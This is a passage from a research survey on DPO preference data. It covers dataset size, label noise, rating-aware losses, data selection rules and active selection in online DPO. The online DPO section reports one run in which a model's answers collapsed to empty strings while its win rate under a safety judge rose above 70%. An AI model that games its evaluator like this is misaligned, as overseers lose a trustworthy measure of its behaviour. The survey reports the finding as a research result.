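Preference pairs cost money, so developers want to know how many they need, and whether a large dataset with careless labels can replace a small one with careful labels. Most experiments in this section use random subsets of a dataset, which provide a baseline for judging better ways to choose pairs.

### Learning curves for random subsets

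In an early experiment on DPO with fewer pairs, *Optimizing LLMs with Direct Preferences*, Bernardelle and Demartini (2024) pooled three public datasets to get 67,248 training pairs. They trained a version of Mistral 7B with DPO on random samples of 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the pool, using three seeds for each size. A judge then compared each model's answers to the MT-Bench questions with the starting model's answers. The gain was the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

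More data generally helped, but the curve was uneven, with a marked dip at 60%. Two of the three runs were very similar, while the third differed at the middle sizes. The researchers also trained on random subsets of each dataset separately.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Highest gain | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 6,048 | 7.5 points | 4.9 points |
| Question answering | 10,320 | 8.5 points | 3.9 points |
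| UltraFeedback | 50,880 | 8.3 points | 7.6 points |
| All three combined | 67,248 | 19.1 points | 15.4 points |

The largest gain from training on the conversational dataset (7,560 pairs before the test pairs were set aside) was about the same as the gain from UltraFeedback, which is eight times larger. But MT-Bench has only 160 prompts. If half the comparisons are ties, the standard error of one model's gain is between five and six points, which is too large to rank the three separate datasets, and the dip at 60% may be chance.

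The result for the combined pool is more convincing. UltraFeedback makes up three quarters of the pool, but adding the other quarter roughly doubled the gain. For UltraFeedback alone, the average gain was close to the highest, so the smaller subsets must have done almost as well as the full dataset. Variety therefore seems to have mattered more than the number of pairs.

More pairs also made little difference in newer experiments on narrower tasks. *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) tested DPO on SysBench, which checks whether a model keeps to standing instructions. Models trained on 5,000, 15,000 and 20,000 pairs satisfied 80.6%, 80.9% and 80.3% of the constraints. The paper's method changes the instruction so that the chosen response fully satisfies it, which removes one source of doubtful pairs. It reached 83.5% with 5,000 pairs, so cleaner pairs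 helped more than extra ones. The larger DPO datasets came from sampling more responses, which may have added little variety.

Extra pairs can also have side effects. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers when a user argued for wrong ones. As the dataset grew, this benefit soon levelled off, but the model became steadily less likely to correct its own wrong answers when the user was right, which a test of resistance to bad arguments alone would not have detected.

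In the *Ultra-DPO* experiment described earlier, win rate kept rising long after preference accuracy had levelled off. The point at which more data stops helping therefore depends on the measure as well as the task.

Reward models also depend on the amount of data. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose with each doubling of the data. The gains were largest on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, averaging 2.4–4.7% per doubling depending on the model. Larger models gained less. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data often didn't help and sometimes made results worse. In one comparison, training on 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

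### A few hundred pairs or fewer

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) tested DPO on tiny datasets. They gave GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, the first three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and asked it to write the other eleven. Each preference pair had Shakespeare's lines as the chosen response and the model's own attempt as the rejected one. They scored the model's output with chrF, which measures how many short sequences of characters a text shares with the original, on a scale from 0 to 100.

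| Pairs | Source of the prompts | Score after DPO | Gain over fine-tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | The sonnets already used for fine-tuning | 41.94 | 0.19 |
| 65 | Sonnets held back from fine-tuning | 41.74 | 0.28 |
| 325 | The same held-back sonnets, with up to five rejected responses each | 41.46 | 0 |

These gains are no larger than the variation between rounds of sampling, which had a standard deviation of 0.28. With 325 pairs, the model scored best before any preference training. Those pairs used only 65 prompts, so the model trained repeatedly on the same chosen text with slightly different rejected responses.

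The model fine-tuned on all the sonnets scored 41.75 without DPO, almost exactly the same as the model fine-tuned on half of them and then trained with DPO on 65 pairs from the rest. Using the second half for DPO therefore raised the score no more than ordinary fine-tuning on the same poems.

The small number of pairs may not be the main reason for the weak results. On a second task, deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, Feng and Yang had 283,011 pairs, yet DPO raised accuracy only from 89.87% to 90.05%. The model is very small, and the loss printed in the paper has no reference model, so it differs from standard DPO. The development set for the sonnets contained only 12 poems. The results are a reason for caution with tiny models and repeated prompts, but they don't establish a minimum number of pairs for a modern model. On newer models, *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports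 gains from as few as 1,000 pairs, though those pairs were selected for a large difference in reasoning quality.

### How many pairs do open training recipes use?

Developers of leading open models use far more preference pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The preference dataset for the reasoning models, Olmo 3 Think, has 200,000 pairs. The dataset for the ordinary chat models, Olmo 3 Instruct, has 259,922, about four times as many as binarised UltraFeedback.

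The developers could make so many pairs because most of them needed no judge. They took the chosen response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the larger model usually writes the better answer. For the Instruct models, they added pairs judged by GPT-4.1 and conversations with several turns. After this stage, the 7B Instruct model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 21.8% to 43.3%, and its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 6.7% to 23.5%.

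When the developers varied the number of pairs, the best number depended on the task. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until the dataset reached about 75,000–100,000 pairs, then levelled off or fell. AIME scores were still rising at that size. The developers therefore tuned dataset size along with the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model.

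The developers trained for one epoch, so doubling the dataset also doubled the number of updates, and the curve mixes the effects of both. Scores may have fallen after 100,000 pairs because the model had moved too far from its starting point, rather than because the extra pairs contained nothing useful. *Olmo 3* favours the first explanation, describing the smaller dataset as a form of early stopping. Training on 200,000 pairs with smaller updates would help separate the two effects. The same doubt applies to any learning curve in which the number of updates grows with the data.

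### Getting more from each pair

Many datasets contain information that DPO discards, such as the ratings in UltraFeedback. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add ratings to the loss. Their two main methods are RDPO (ratings DPO, unrelated to the robust loss rDPO) and ML-RDPO (maximum-likelihood RDPO).

Write g for the score gap, which is negative if the rejected response has the higher rating. RDPO's loss is

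−log σ(m − (β/β₁) g),

where m is the margin and β₁ controls how far the method trusts the ratings. A smaller β₁ means more trust. In the main experiments, both β and β₁ were 0.1, so the loss was simply −log σ(m − g). A pair with a score gap of 2 then starts with a weight of 0.88, and its margin must reach 2.9 before the loss falls to 0.34. Ordinary DPO starts every pair at 0.5 and reaches the same loss at a margin of 0.9. RDPO therefore pushes clear preferences further than close ones.

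ML-RDPO adds a second term to the DPO loss ℓ(m):

ℓ(m) + (g − m)² / (2V).

The new term pulls the margin towards the score gap. V is the assumed variance of the errors in the score gaps, so a smaller V gives the score gaps more weight. ML-RDPO can also use pairs without ratings by leaving out the second term for them, while RDPO needs a score gap for every pair.

The experiments use V = 0.01, which makes the second term so strong that the margin settles almost exactly at the score gap and the label has little effect. ML-RDPO is then nearly the same as Distilled DPO, an older method that learns from ratings alone. Viano and colleagues report that ML-RDPO did better, but they trained Distilled DPO at a tenth of ML-RDPO's learning rate, which may explain some of the difference.

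### Do ratings reduce the number of pairs needed?

In theory, ratings can greatly reduce the number of pairs needed. When one response is far better than the other, nearly every labeller picks it, so the labels reveal little about how large the difference is. This is why the known error bounds for DPO grow exponentially with R, the largest possible reward. Ratings measure the difference directly, and ML-RDPO's bound grows only with R² + V. With accurate ratings and R = 3, this bound requires at least 20 times fewer pairs, ignoring constants.

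RDPO's bound depends on the smaller of two errors: the error from learning with labels alone and the error in the ratings. Adding pairs reduces only the first error. Ratings should therefore help most when pairs are scarce, and a developer with more pairs should trust the ratings less. But the developer would have to know both errors to set β₁ exactly as the theory recommends.

Viano and colleagues tested the methods on binarised UltraFeedback with three starting models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the trained models' answers with GPT-4's on the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts. RDPO was best in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark, ML-RDPO in two, and RPO, another method that uses ratings, in one. These results support using ratings, but they come from the full dataset. A direct test of whether ratings save data would compare how well DPO and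 RDPO perform as the dataset shrinks.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B with RDPO after deliberately swapping the two scores in 10% or 30% of the pairs. With high trust in the ratings (β₁ = 1/40), performance fell quickly as swaps increased, but with β₁ = 1/10 it hardly changed. Adding random noise to the scores gave a similar pattern. In a separate test on Mistral 7B, ML-RDPO still beat DPO when half the pairs had no ratings.

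This experiment swapped the scores but left the labels correct, so it doesn't show how well RDPO works with flipped labels. Under RDPO, a swapped score gap only reduces a pair's weight. With a gap of 2 and β₁ = 1/10, the starting weight drops from 0.88 to 0.12, but the update still favours the chosen response. Swapped scores affect ML-RDPO more, because at V = 0.01 a swapped gap of 2 pulls the margin to about −2, which teaches the model to prefer the worse response even though the label is right.

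If a label is flipped but the ratings are right, the score gap is negative, and RDPO reduces the wrong label's influence. This doesn't work on UltraFeedback because its labels come from the ratings, so when a label is wrong, the ratings are wrong too. The protection would require ratings from a separate source.

### How many clean pairs is a noisy pair worth?

Chowdhury and colleagues proved an error bound for rDPO in which n pairs with a flip rate of ε are equivalent to n(1 − 2ε)² clean pairs.

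| Flip rate | Worth compared with clean pairs | Clean equivalent of 61,100 pairs | Pairs needed to match 10,000 clean ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81% | 49,500 | 12,300 |
| 10% | 64% | 39,100 | 15,600 |
| 20% | 36% | 22,000 | 27,800 |
| 30% | 16% | 9,800 | 62,500 |
| 40% | 4% | 2,400 | 250,000 |

Discarding a fifth of the pairs at random reduces the dataset's usefulness to 80% of the original, while flipping a fifth of the labels reduces it to 36%. A wrong label does more harm than a missing one because it also cancels out a correct label.

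Errors already in the labels don't change the fraction of a dataset's value that remains after random flipping. If a share a of the original labels is wrong and a researcher flips a share b at random, the signal becomes (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b). Flipping 20% of the labels therefore multiplies the signal by 0.6 and leaves 0.6² = 36% of the dataset's earlier value, even if the original error rate is unknown.

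The formula can also help a developer decide how to spend a labelling budget. Suppose each label has a 20% chance of being wrong and the developer can pay for three more labels. Putting all three on one pair and taking the majority gives an error rate of 10.4%, which makes the pair worth 0.63 of a clean one. Putting one label on each of three different pairs gives a total worth 1.08 clean pairs. New pairs are the better purchase if prompts and responses are cheap, although repeated labels also show how often labellers disagree.

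### When more pairs do not make up for errors

The estimate of how many extra pairs offset wrong labels depends on the same assumptions as the rDPO bound, including random flips, a known flip rate, training responses that cover the relevant features, and a log-linear model. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, and the actual error may follow a different curve.

Ordinary DPO doesn't correct for flipped labels, so extra data only partly helps. With more pairs, it identifies the better response more reliably, but the preferences it learns stay too weak, however large the dataset. Im and Li's result on ranking accuracy contains the same factor of (1 − 2ε)², so for DPO this factor is best read as showing how many extra pairs are needed to offset the effect of wrong labels on ranking.

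Extra data can make results worse when the labelling errors follow a pattern, such as a preference for long answers. Repeated prompts also add less than the formula suggests, because it assumes that every pair brings new information. The sonnet experiment illustrates this shortfall.

If the learning curve is so flat that 5,000 pairs work as well as 20,000, the formula implies that flipping 25% of the labels in the larger set should do no harm, since that leaves the equivalent of 5,000 clean pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), the source of Olmo 3's pairing rule, reports a result that fits this prediction. It compared labels based on model size with labels from GPT-4o. The two agreed on 80.5% of pairs and led to similar performance except on AlpacaEval 2. If GPT-4o was always right, the size-based labels were equivalent to only 37% as many clean pairs, yet performance barely suffered.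 Many of the disputed pairs may also have contained responses of similar quality, for which a wrong label matters little.

Flipped labels may still reduce performance more than the formula predicts, because a model can memorise a wrong label, whereas a missing pair only leaves it with less to learn from. In the 2026 benchmark by Luo and colleagues, DPO scored about eight points lower when 20% of the labels were flipped.

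### Experiments that vary both size and flip rate

Most studies vary either the number of pairs or the share of wrong labels, but not both. Bernardelle and Demartini varied the number of pairs without changing the labels. Cho and colleagues flipped between 0% and 30% of the labels but kept the dataset the same size.

The clearest experiments that vary both the number of pairs and the share of wrong labels are simulations. Im and Li's simulation, described earlier, used training sets of 200, 600 or 2,000 points, and accuracy held up to higher flip rates with the larger sets. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) used a small neural network with several dataset sizes and noise levels. With less noise, the learned rewards were closer to the best possible result, and the outcome varied less between runs.

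Shen and colleagues tested dataset size and flipped labels separately on the same reward models, so their results allow a rough check of how much data it takes to offset wrong labels. Flipping 30% of the labels should reduce accuracy as much as keeping only 16% of the data, which is the same as halving it 2.6 times. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where each doubling of the data added 2.4–4.7%, the predicted loss is about 6–12%. The four models lost 5.6–15.1% of their peak accuracy. The match is reasonable, but it only covers how well reward models rank existing responses. The flips also pushed the predicted preferences towards 50%, which accuracy doesn't measure.

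A similar check for DPO would be inexpensive. The formula predicts that Luo and colleagues' 19,852 pairs are equivalent to about 12,700 unflipped pairs when 10% of labels are flipped, 7,100 when 20% are flipped and 3,200 when 30% are flipped. Training on random subsets of those sizes with the original labels, for the same number of updates, would show whether the models match those trained on the flipped data. If the smaller, unflipped sets gave better models, wrong labels would be harming DPO more than the formula predicts, and collecting more pairs would be a poor substitute for checking the labels.

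## Which pairs should be kept when the dataset is cut?

A developer who can tell useful pairs from harmful ones should be able to cut a dataset better than random selection. Researchers have tried five main selection rules, which use different signals. Some need far more computing than others before the final training run.

| Rule | Pairs to keep | Work needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Large score gap | A reward model rates the chosen response far above the rejected one | Score every response once |
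| Large margin | A DPO-trained model's implicit reward strongly favours the chosen response | Train a small model on a few pairs, then compute each response's probability before and after |
| Low validation loss | Models trained on other pairs agree with the label | Train several models on parts of the dataset |
| Influence | A training step on the pair also improves results on held-out pairs | Compute a gradient for every pair |
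| Evaluator agreement | Several evaluators give the same verdict | Run every evaluator on every response |

The second and third rules both rank pairs by margin and differ only in the model used to compute it. Validation loss is −log σ(m), where m is the margin under a model that did not train on the pair, so the pairs with the lowest validation loss are those with the largest margins under that model.

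Developers already use the first rule. According to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), a judge model rated several answers to each prompt from 1 to 10, and the developers paired the best answer with the worst. For helpfulness, they kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the worst. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes a milder filter that removes only pairs whose rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one.

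### Combining a reward model's gap with a margin

*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that random errors shrink the preferences a model learns. Errors rarely reverse a label when the two responses differ greatly in quality, so training on pairs with large gaps should offset the shrinkage. But the measured gap can depend on which model is used to measure it. On UltraFeedback, gaps from a reward model correlated only weakly with margins from a DPO-trained model, while margins from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters agreed closely.

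Their method, BeeS, therefore combines both signals. It trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs and uses it to compute a margin for every pair. A separate reward model supplies a score gap. BeeS cuts off extreme values and rescales each signal to lie between 0 and 1, as a rough probability that the label is right. It then combines the two probabilities, p₁ and p₂:

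p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)].

Two values of 0.8 give 0.94, while 0.95 and 0.2 give 0.83. A pair with two fairly good signals therefore ranks above a pair with one excellent signal and one poor signal. The formula assumes that errors in the two signals are independent.

Deng and colleagues first trained the 3B model on 2,000 pairs chosen in different ways. The table gives the win rates, as judged by GPT-4.

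| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Largest score gap | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Largest margin | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Margin nearest zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative margin | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| BeeS | 83.3% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Full dataset | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Neither signal was reliable alone. Pairs with the largest margins did worse than random pairs on TL;DR, and selecting pairs with the largest score gaps brought no benefit on HH-RLHF. Pairs with the most negative margins were harmful on all three datasets, but the training loss fell as quickly on them as on pairs with the largest margins, so a developer could not detect the harm from the training loss alone.

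Deng and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2 to compare training on 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs, about 10% of the dataset, with training on all of it. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate, then the raw win rate.

| Starting model | Full dataset | Random 10% | BeeS 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 17.3%, 15.3% | 12.3%, 11.0% | 19.5%, 19.1% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 28.6%, 26.5% | 22.7%, 24.6% | 30.0%, 30.5% |
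| Mistral 7B Instruct | 18.0%, 18.8% | Not reported | 26.0%, 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 39.7%, 38.2% | Not reported | 46.2%, 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Instruct | 50.0%, 46.8% | Not reported | 50.2%, 49.7% |

The paper reports gains of 3 to 8 points over the full dataset. This range matches the table only if one takes whichever win rate, with or without the length correction, improved more for each model. Mistral gained 8.0 points with the correction and 1.8 without it, while the 14B model gained 0.2 with it and 2.9 without it.

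Every model trained for two epochs, so those trained on the full dataset received ten times as many updates as those trained on a subset, and some may have trained for too long. Overtraining can't explain the result for the Llama models, because training on the random subset was just as short and gave worse results than the full dataset. BeeS beat the random subset by about seven points after length correction. Most of this gain came from the margins. Selecting pairs by margin without the reward model gave scores of 19.3% and 29.7% on the two Llama models.

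### Selective DPO: keeping the pairs with low validation loss

To find the pairs that are too difficult for a given model, Gao and colleagues first recorded each held-out pair's "learned step", the point in training after which its margin stayed above 0.4. Four models, each trained on ten random subsets, learned 300 test pairs in much the same order across the 40 runs. Tracking every pair throughout training takes a lot of computation, so they used validation loss instead, which had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the learned step for each model.

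Their method, Selective DPO, works in three steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into halves and train one helper model on each. Do this three times, for six helper models in all.
2. Compute each pair's loss under the three helpers that did not train on it, and take the average.
3. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss and run DPO on them, from easiest to most difficult.

Six runs on half the data take as much training as three epochs of DPO on the full dataset. The final run, also on half the pairs, brings the total to about 3.5 epochs.

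Gao and colleagues kept the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback and compared the results with those of DPO trained on the whole dataset. WPO, another variant of DPO, performed best among the competing methods.

| Model and AlpacaEval 2 win rate | DPO | WPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, raw | 12.5% | 23.7% | 28.9% |
| Mistral 7B, length-controlled | 15.1% | 24.4% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, raw | 15.5% | 22.2% | 25.3% |
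| Llama 3 8B, length-controlled | 18.2% | 23.1% | 24.9% |

The reported gains of 9 to 16 points are in raw win rate. After length correction, the gains are 12.0 points for Mistral and 6.7 for Llama, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. They also took the DPO scores from an earlier paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. They did rerun WPO on Llama, where their method leads by about two points after length correction.

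Leaving out the difficult pairs produced most of the benefit, and ordering the remaining pairs from easy to difficult added little. In a separate comparison on four models and two datasets, Gao and colleagues got similar results whether they sorted or shuffled the easiest pairs.

### Are the difficult pairs mislabelled?

A pair's validation loss could be high simply because its label is wrong. Gao and colleagues tested this on Mistral 7B and dpo-mix-7k by flipping the labels of the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Performance still fell when training reached those pairs. Mixing random pairs into every batch and changing the learning rate didn't prevent the fall either.

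The flipping test suggests that fewer than half of the difficult pairs are mislabelled, but they could still be mislabelled more often than the other pairs. Difficult pairs did more damage on UltraFeedback, which has more known labelling errors, so wrong labels may explain some of the damage.

The pairs with the most negative margins in *Less is More* are a better place to look for wrong labels. They made up about 3% of UltraFeedback, compared with the 40% that Gao and colleagues flipped, and training on them produced a far worse model than training on random pairs. A dataset could easily have a small group of mostly wrong labels with the most negative margins and a much larger group of close calls next to it.

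Gao and colleagues' other explanation is that difficult pairs exceed a model's capacity. They trained Qwen2.5 models on dpo-mix-7k, with the pairs sorted from easy to difficult, and fitted a curve to the win rates from ten runs per model. The share of the data that gave the best fitted win rate rose from 64% for the 3B model to 81% for the 14B model. This fits their explanation, but a larger share also meant more updates, as in the Olmo 3 learning curves, so the 14B model's best share may have been larger only because that model tolerated longer training.

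### Does a pair's value depend on the model?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured value more directly, by estimating each pair's influence on held-out pairs. A pair's gradient shows how the model's weights would have to change to alter the loss on that pair. Influence is the product

(average gradient over the held-out pairs) · (gradient of the training pair).

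A positive value means that a training step on the pair also lowers the held-out loss.

Zhang and colleagues computed influence for 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, and then continued training separately on the lowest, middle and highest thirds. Training on the lowest third raised the loss on held-out pairs. Training on the highest third lowered the loss at first and then raised it, a sign of overfitting. Only the middle third lowered it steadily. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the held-out labels are imperfect, so training pairs that match them too closely can mislead the model.

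The exact calculation took about ten hours for 5,000 pairs on the 1B model, while its substitute, LossDiff-IRM, took five minutes. For each pair, LossDiff-IRM measures the margin and how much the loss drops after the model trains on the held-out pairs, then keeps pairs in the middle range of both. Its selections overlapped with the exact method's by 70–78%.

The table gives length-controlled win rates against the fine-tuned starting model on AlpacaEval's prompts. Each selection rule kept 64% of the training pairs.

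| Training pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4% | 63.9% |
| Random | 75.9% | 64.1% |
| Selected by GPT-4 ratings | 81.1% | 63.8% |
| Selected by a reward model | 83.8% | 69.4% |
| Selected by LossDiff-IRM | 87.1% | 71.5% |
| Only the pairs LossDiff-IRM dropped | 61.2% | 58.3% |

Across all models and benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 13.58% over training on the full dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B with DPO, a relative gain of 11.4% corresponds to 8.8 percentage points.

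They conclude that the value of a pair depends on the model. GPT-4's ratings helped Llama but not Qwen, and the selected sets overlapped more within a model family than between families. But the dependence seems modest. Gao and colleagues trained a 7B model using a 3B model's difficulty ranking, and the result was only slightly worse than with the 7B model's own ranking. Deng and colleagues used margins from one 3B Llama model to choose pairs for Mistral and Qwen models too.

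### Large, medium or small margins?

These studies disagree about which margins to prefer. Deng and colleagues keep the pairs with the largest margins, while Zhang and colleagues drop them. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends keeping the pairs with the smallest margins, on the grounds that they produce larger gradients and teach the model more.

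A larger gradient doesn't make a pair more useful, since a flipped label also produces a larger gradient. In the 2,000-pair test, pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs on all three datasets. They may still be useful with a different kind of training, and MixDPO, covered in the next section, uses pairs with small score gaps.

The conflict over the largest margins may come from how each team measured them. Deng and colleagues' small model had been trained on only 2,000 pairs, so most of the pairs it scored were not in its training data. Zhang and colleagues' model had already been trained for an epoch on the pairs it scored, so a large margin could mean that it had memorised the pair, even with a wrong label. Measuring margins on pairs the model has not been trained on, as Gao and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

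### Does the gap matter, or the chosen response?

Pairs with a large score gap usually have a good chosen response, so selecting for the gap also selects for the quality of the chosen response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) separated these two factors. A reward model ranked five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, and the researchers trained the same 8B model, Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, on different combinations of these responses. The starting model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

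| Chosen response | Rejected response | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Changing the chosen response moved the win rate by almost 11 points, while changing the rejected one moved it by at most 3. In a second experiment, better chosen responses added 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap between chosen and rejected responses stayed about the same. Widening that gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the chosen responses stayed the same. Ordinary fine-tuning on the best responses alone reached 35.8%.

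Pan and colleagues explain this with a formula for the model that minimises the DPO loss when chosen and rejected responses come from separate distributions, π_c and π_r:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · [π_c(y | x) / π_r(y | x)]^(1/β).

Responses that are common among the chosen ones and rare among the rejected ones gain the most probability. Replacing a bad rejected response with a worse one barely changes the ratio of these two frequencies for good responses.

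*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* puts more weight on the gap, or "delta", between the chosen and rejected responses. In its simplest experiment, a 3B Llama model initially wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. Using DPO instead, on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, raised it to 81.1. The model learned to add headings and wrote far more than either example contained. This effect is useful when the responses differ in quality, but it also risks exaggerating differences in style.

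The main experiment used the same starting model as Pan and colleagues. Its chosen responses came from a 3B Qwen model and its rejected ones from a 1.5B model. DPO on these pairs raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data gave 63.0, although GPT-4o had rated that dataset's chosen responses at 4.44 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for the 3B model's.

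The researchers then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. Performance rose with the average score gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on the five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen responses also helped, but only until they matched the starting model's ability. Pairing the 72B model's responses with those of the 32B or 14B model made the trained model worse. Both responses in these pairs were probably much better than the model's own, and DPO lowered the probability of both.

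The two papers agree that widening an already adequate quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses helps little. They disagree about chosen responses that are better than the model's own. This may be partly because Pan and colleagues' poorer chosen responses fell below the starting model's level, where the delta-learning experiments also showed smaller gains. On this evidence, it is sensible to keep pairs with a good chosen response and a minimum gap, as the LLM-jp-4 developers did, rather than select pairs for the largest gaps alone.

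### Requiring several evaluators to agree

In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) applied a much stricter filter to answers the model had just written. Mistral 7B wrote four answers to each of 13,559 prompts. Three copies of an 8B Qwen model rated each answer from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factual accuracy and one for conciseness. A fourth copy looked for flaws and could subtract up to 0.15 from each rating.

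The method, DMAPO, labels an answer good if all three of its ratings are at least 7 and bad if all three are at most 4, provided the ratings don't vary too much. Only 1,871 of 54,236 answers (3.45%) met these criteria. Because these answers are labelled individually rather than in pairs, Yao and colleagues trained on them with KTO instead of DPO.

The trained model scored 7.50 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.41 for the starting model and 7.10 for a model trained on a random set of the same size. DPO scored higher with 742 pairs built from the selected answers (7.35) than with 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs (7.08), but the selected answers also differed in coming from the model itself. GPT-4o rated DMAPO's answers better than a SimPO model's on 50% of 129 held-out prompts and worse on 27%, with ties on the rest.

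However, the mathematics score fell from 6.45 to 5.70, perhaps because the conciseness rating penalised long derivations. With Llama 3.1 8B, the MT-Bench score also fell slightly, from 7.85 to 7.80.

The MT-Bench scores also don't track how much the selected set changed. Switching to a different evaluator changed up to 29% of the set but never lowered the score below 7.45. Removing the flaw-finding step added only about 9% more answers, yet the score fell to 7.24. MT-Bench has only 80 conversations, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

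The filter reduces training time but not total computing time. The whole process took 13.8 hours on an A100 GPU, of which training took 0.6 hours.

### Active selection in online DPO

In online DPO, the model writes new answers throughout training and a judge labels them. Active selection is meant to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing the most informative pairs before the judge labels them. Oh and colleagues tested a method that first picks the prompts on which the model is least certain, then the pairs of answers whose implicit rewards differ most. They compared it with random selection, using the same number of labels and three seeds. The table shows win rates against the starting model on harmlessness prompts.

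| Model | Skywork judge: random, active | GPT-5-mini judge: random, active |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.1%, 72.7% | 85.5%, 78.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 60.9%, 61.5% | 85.1%, 66.4% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.6%, 72.7% | 68.5%, 65.1% |

Random selection did better than active selection in five of the six comparisons. It also took only 9 seconds per cycle of choosing and training, compared with 181 seconds for active selection.

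Active selection helped when training was close to collapse. With a weak reward model as the judge, Gemma's accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 12.4 points under random selection and 0.4 points under active selection. The random-selection results varied widely between seeds because only some runs collapsed.

Win rates did not reveal these collapses. In one Gemma run judged by a safety scorer, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to none, and all 16 sampled answers were empty by step 500. The win rate had nevertheless risen above 70%. Empty answers are harmless, so the safety scorer would not penalise them.

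Oh and colleagues tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. A method that selects for variety among the pairs might do better.

### Why filtering can work when active selection does not

A fixed dataset such as UltraFeedback contains answers from many models and labels of uneven quality, so a filter can remove pairs that would make the model worse. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the current model wrote all the answers, and the same judge labelled them and scored the final result. By that judge's standard, no labels were wrong. The answers were also typical of what the model needed to improve, so a random pair was about as useful as a carefully chosen one.

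Active selection chooses pairs before they are labelled, so it can measure how strongly the model prefers one answer but not whether the label will match that preference. The size of the margin alone therefore cannot separate pairs with large positive margins from pairs with large negative ones. In Deng and colleagues' test on UltraFeedback, selecting the pairs with the largest positive margins gave a win rate of 89.8%, while selecting those with the most negative margins gave 37.0%.

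Filtering after labelling can help even with fresh answers. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds of DPO in which Llama 3 8B Instruct generated new answers to 20,000 prompts per round and a reward model labelled them. Keeping only the best 5,000 pairs per round raised the final length-controlled win rate from 44.5% to 48.5%. They did not try 5,000 random pairs, so shorter training may explain some of the gain. Yao and colleagues compared their filtered answers with a random set of the same size, and training on the filtered answers gave better results.

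Filtering a labelled dataset reduces training time, but the developer has already paid for every label. Active selection is meant to reduce the number of labels needed, which could justify its slow computation if people had to judge each pair. But Oh and colleagues found that it gave no consistent gain for the same number of labels, so there was no saving in labels to justify the extra computing time.

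## Does the order of training pairs matter?

A developer who suspects that some pairs are too difficult can keep every pair and train on them in a planned order, usually from easy to difficult, instead of deleting the difficult ones. This is called curriculum learning, and Yoshua Bengio and colleagues tested it on neural networks in 2009. The hope is that a model will cope better with subtle distinctions after learning clear ones.

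Standard DPO shuffles its training pairs, but Gao and colleagues found that models still learn them in much the same order from run to run. A planned order therefore has to improve on the order in which models already learn shuffled pairs.

### Difficulty, schedule and reference model

Planning a curriculum means deciding how to measure difficulty, how fast to introduce difficult pairs, and whether to update the reference model during training.

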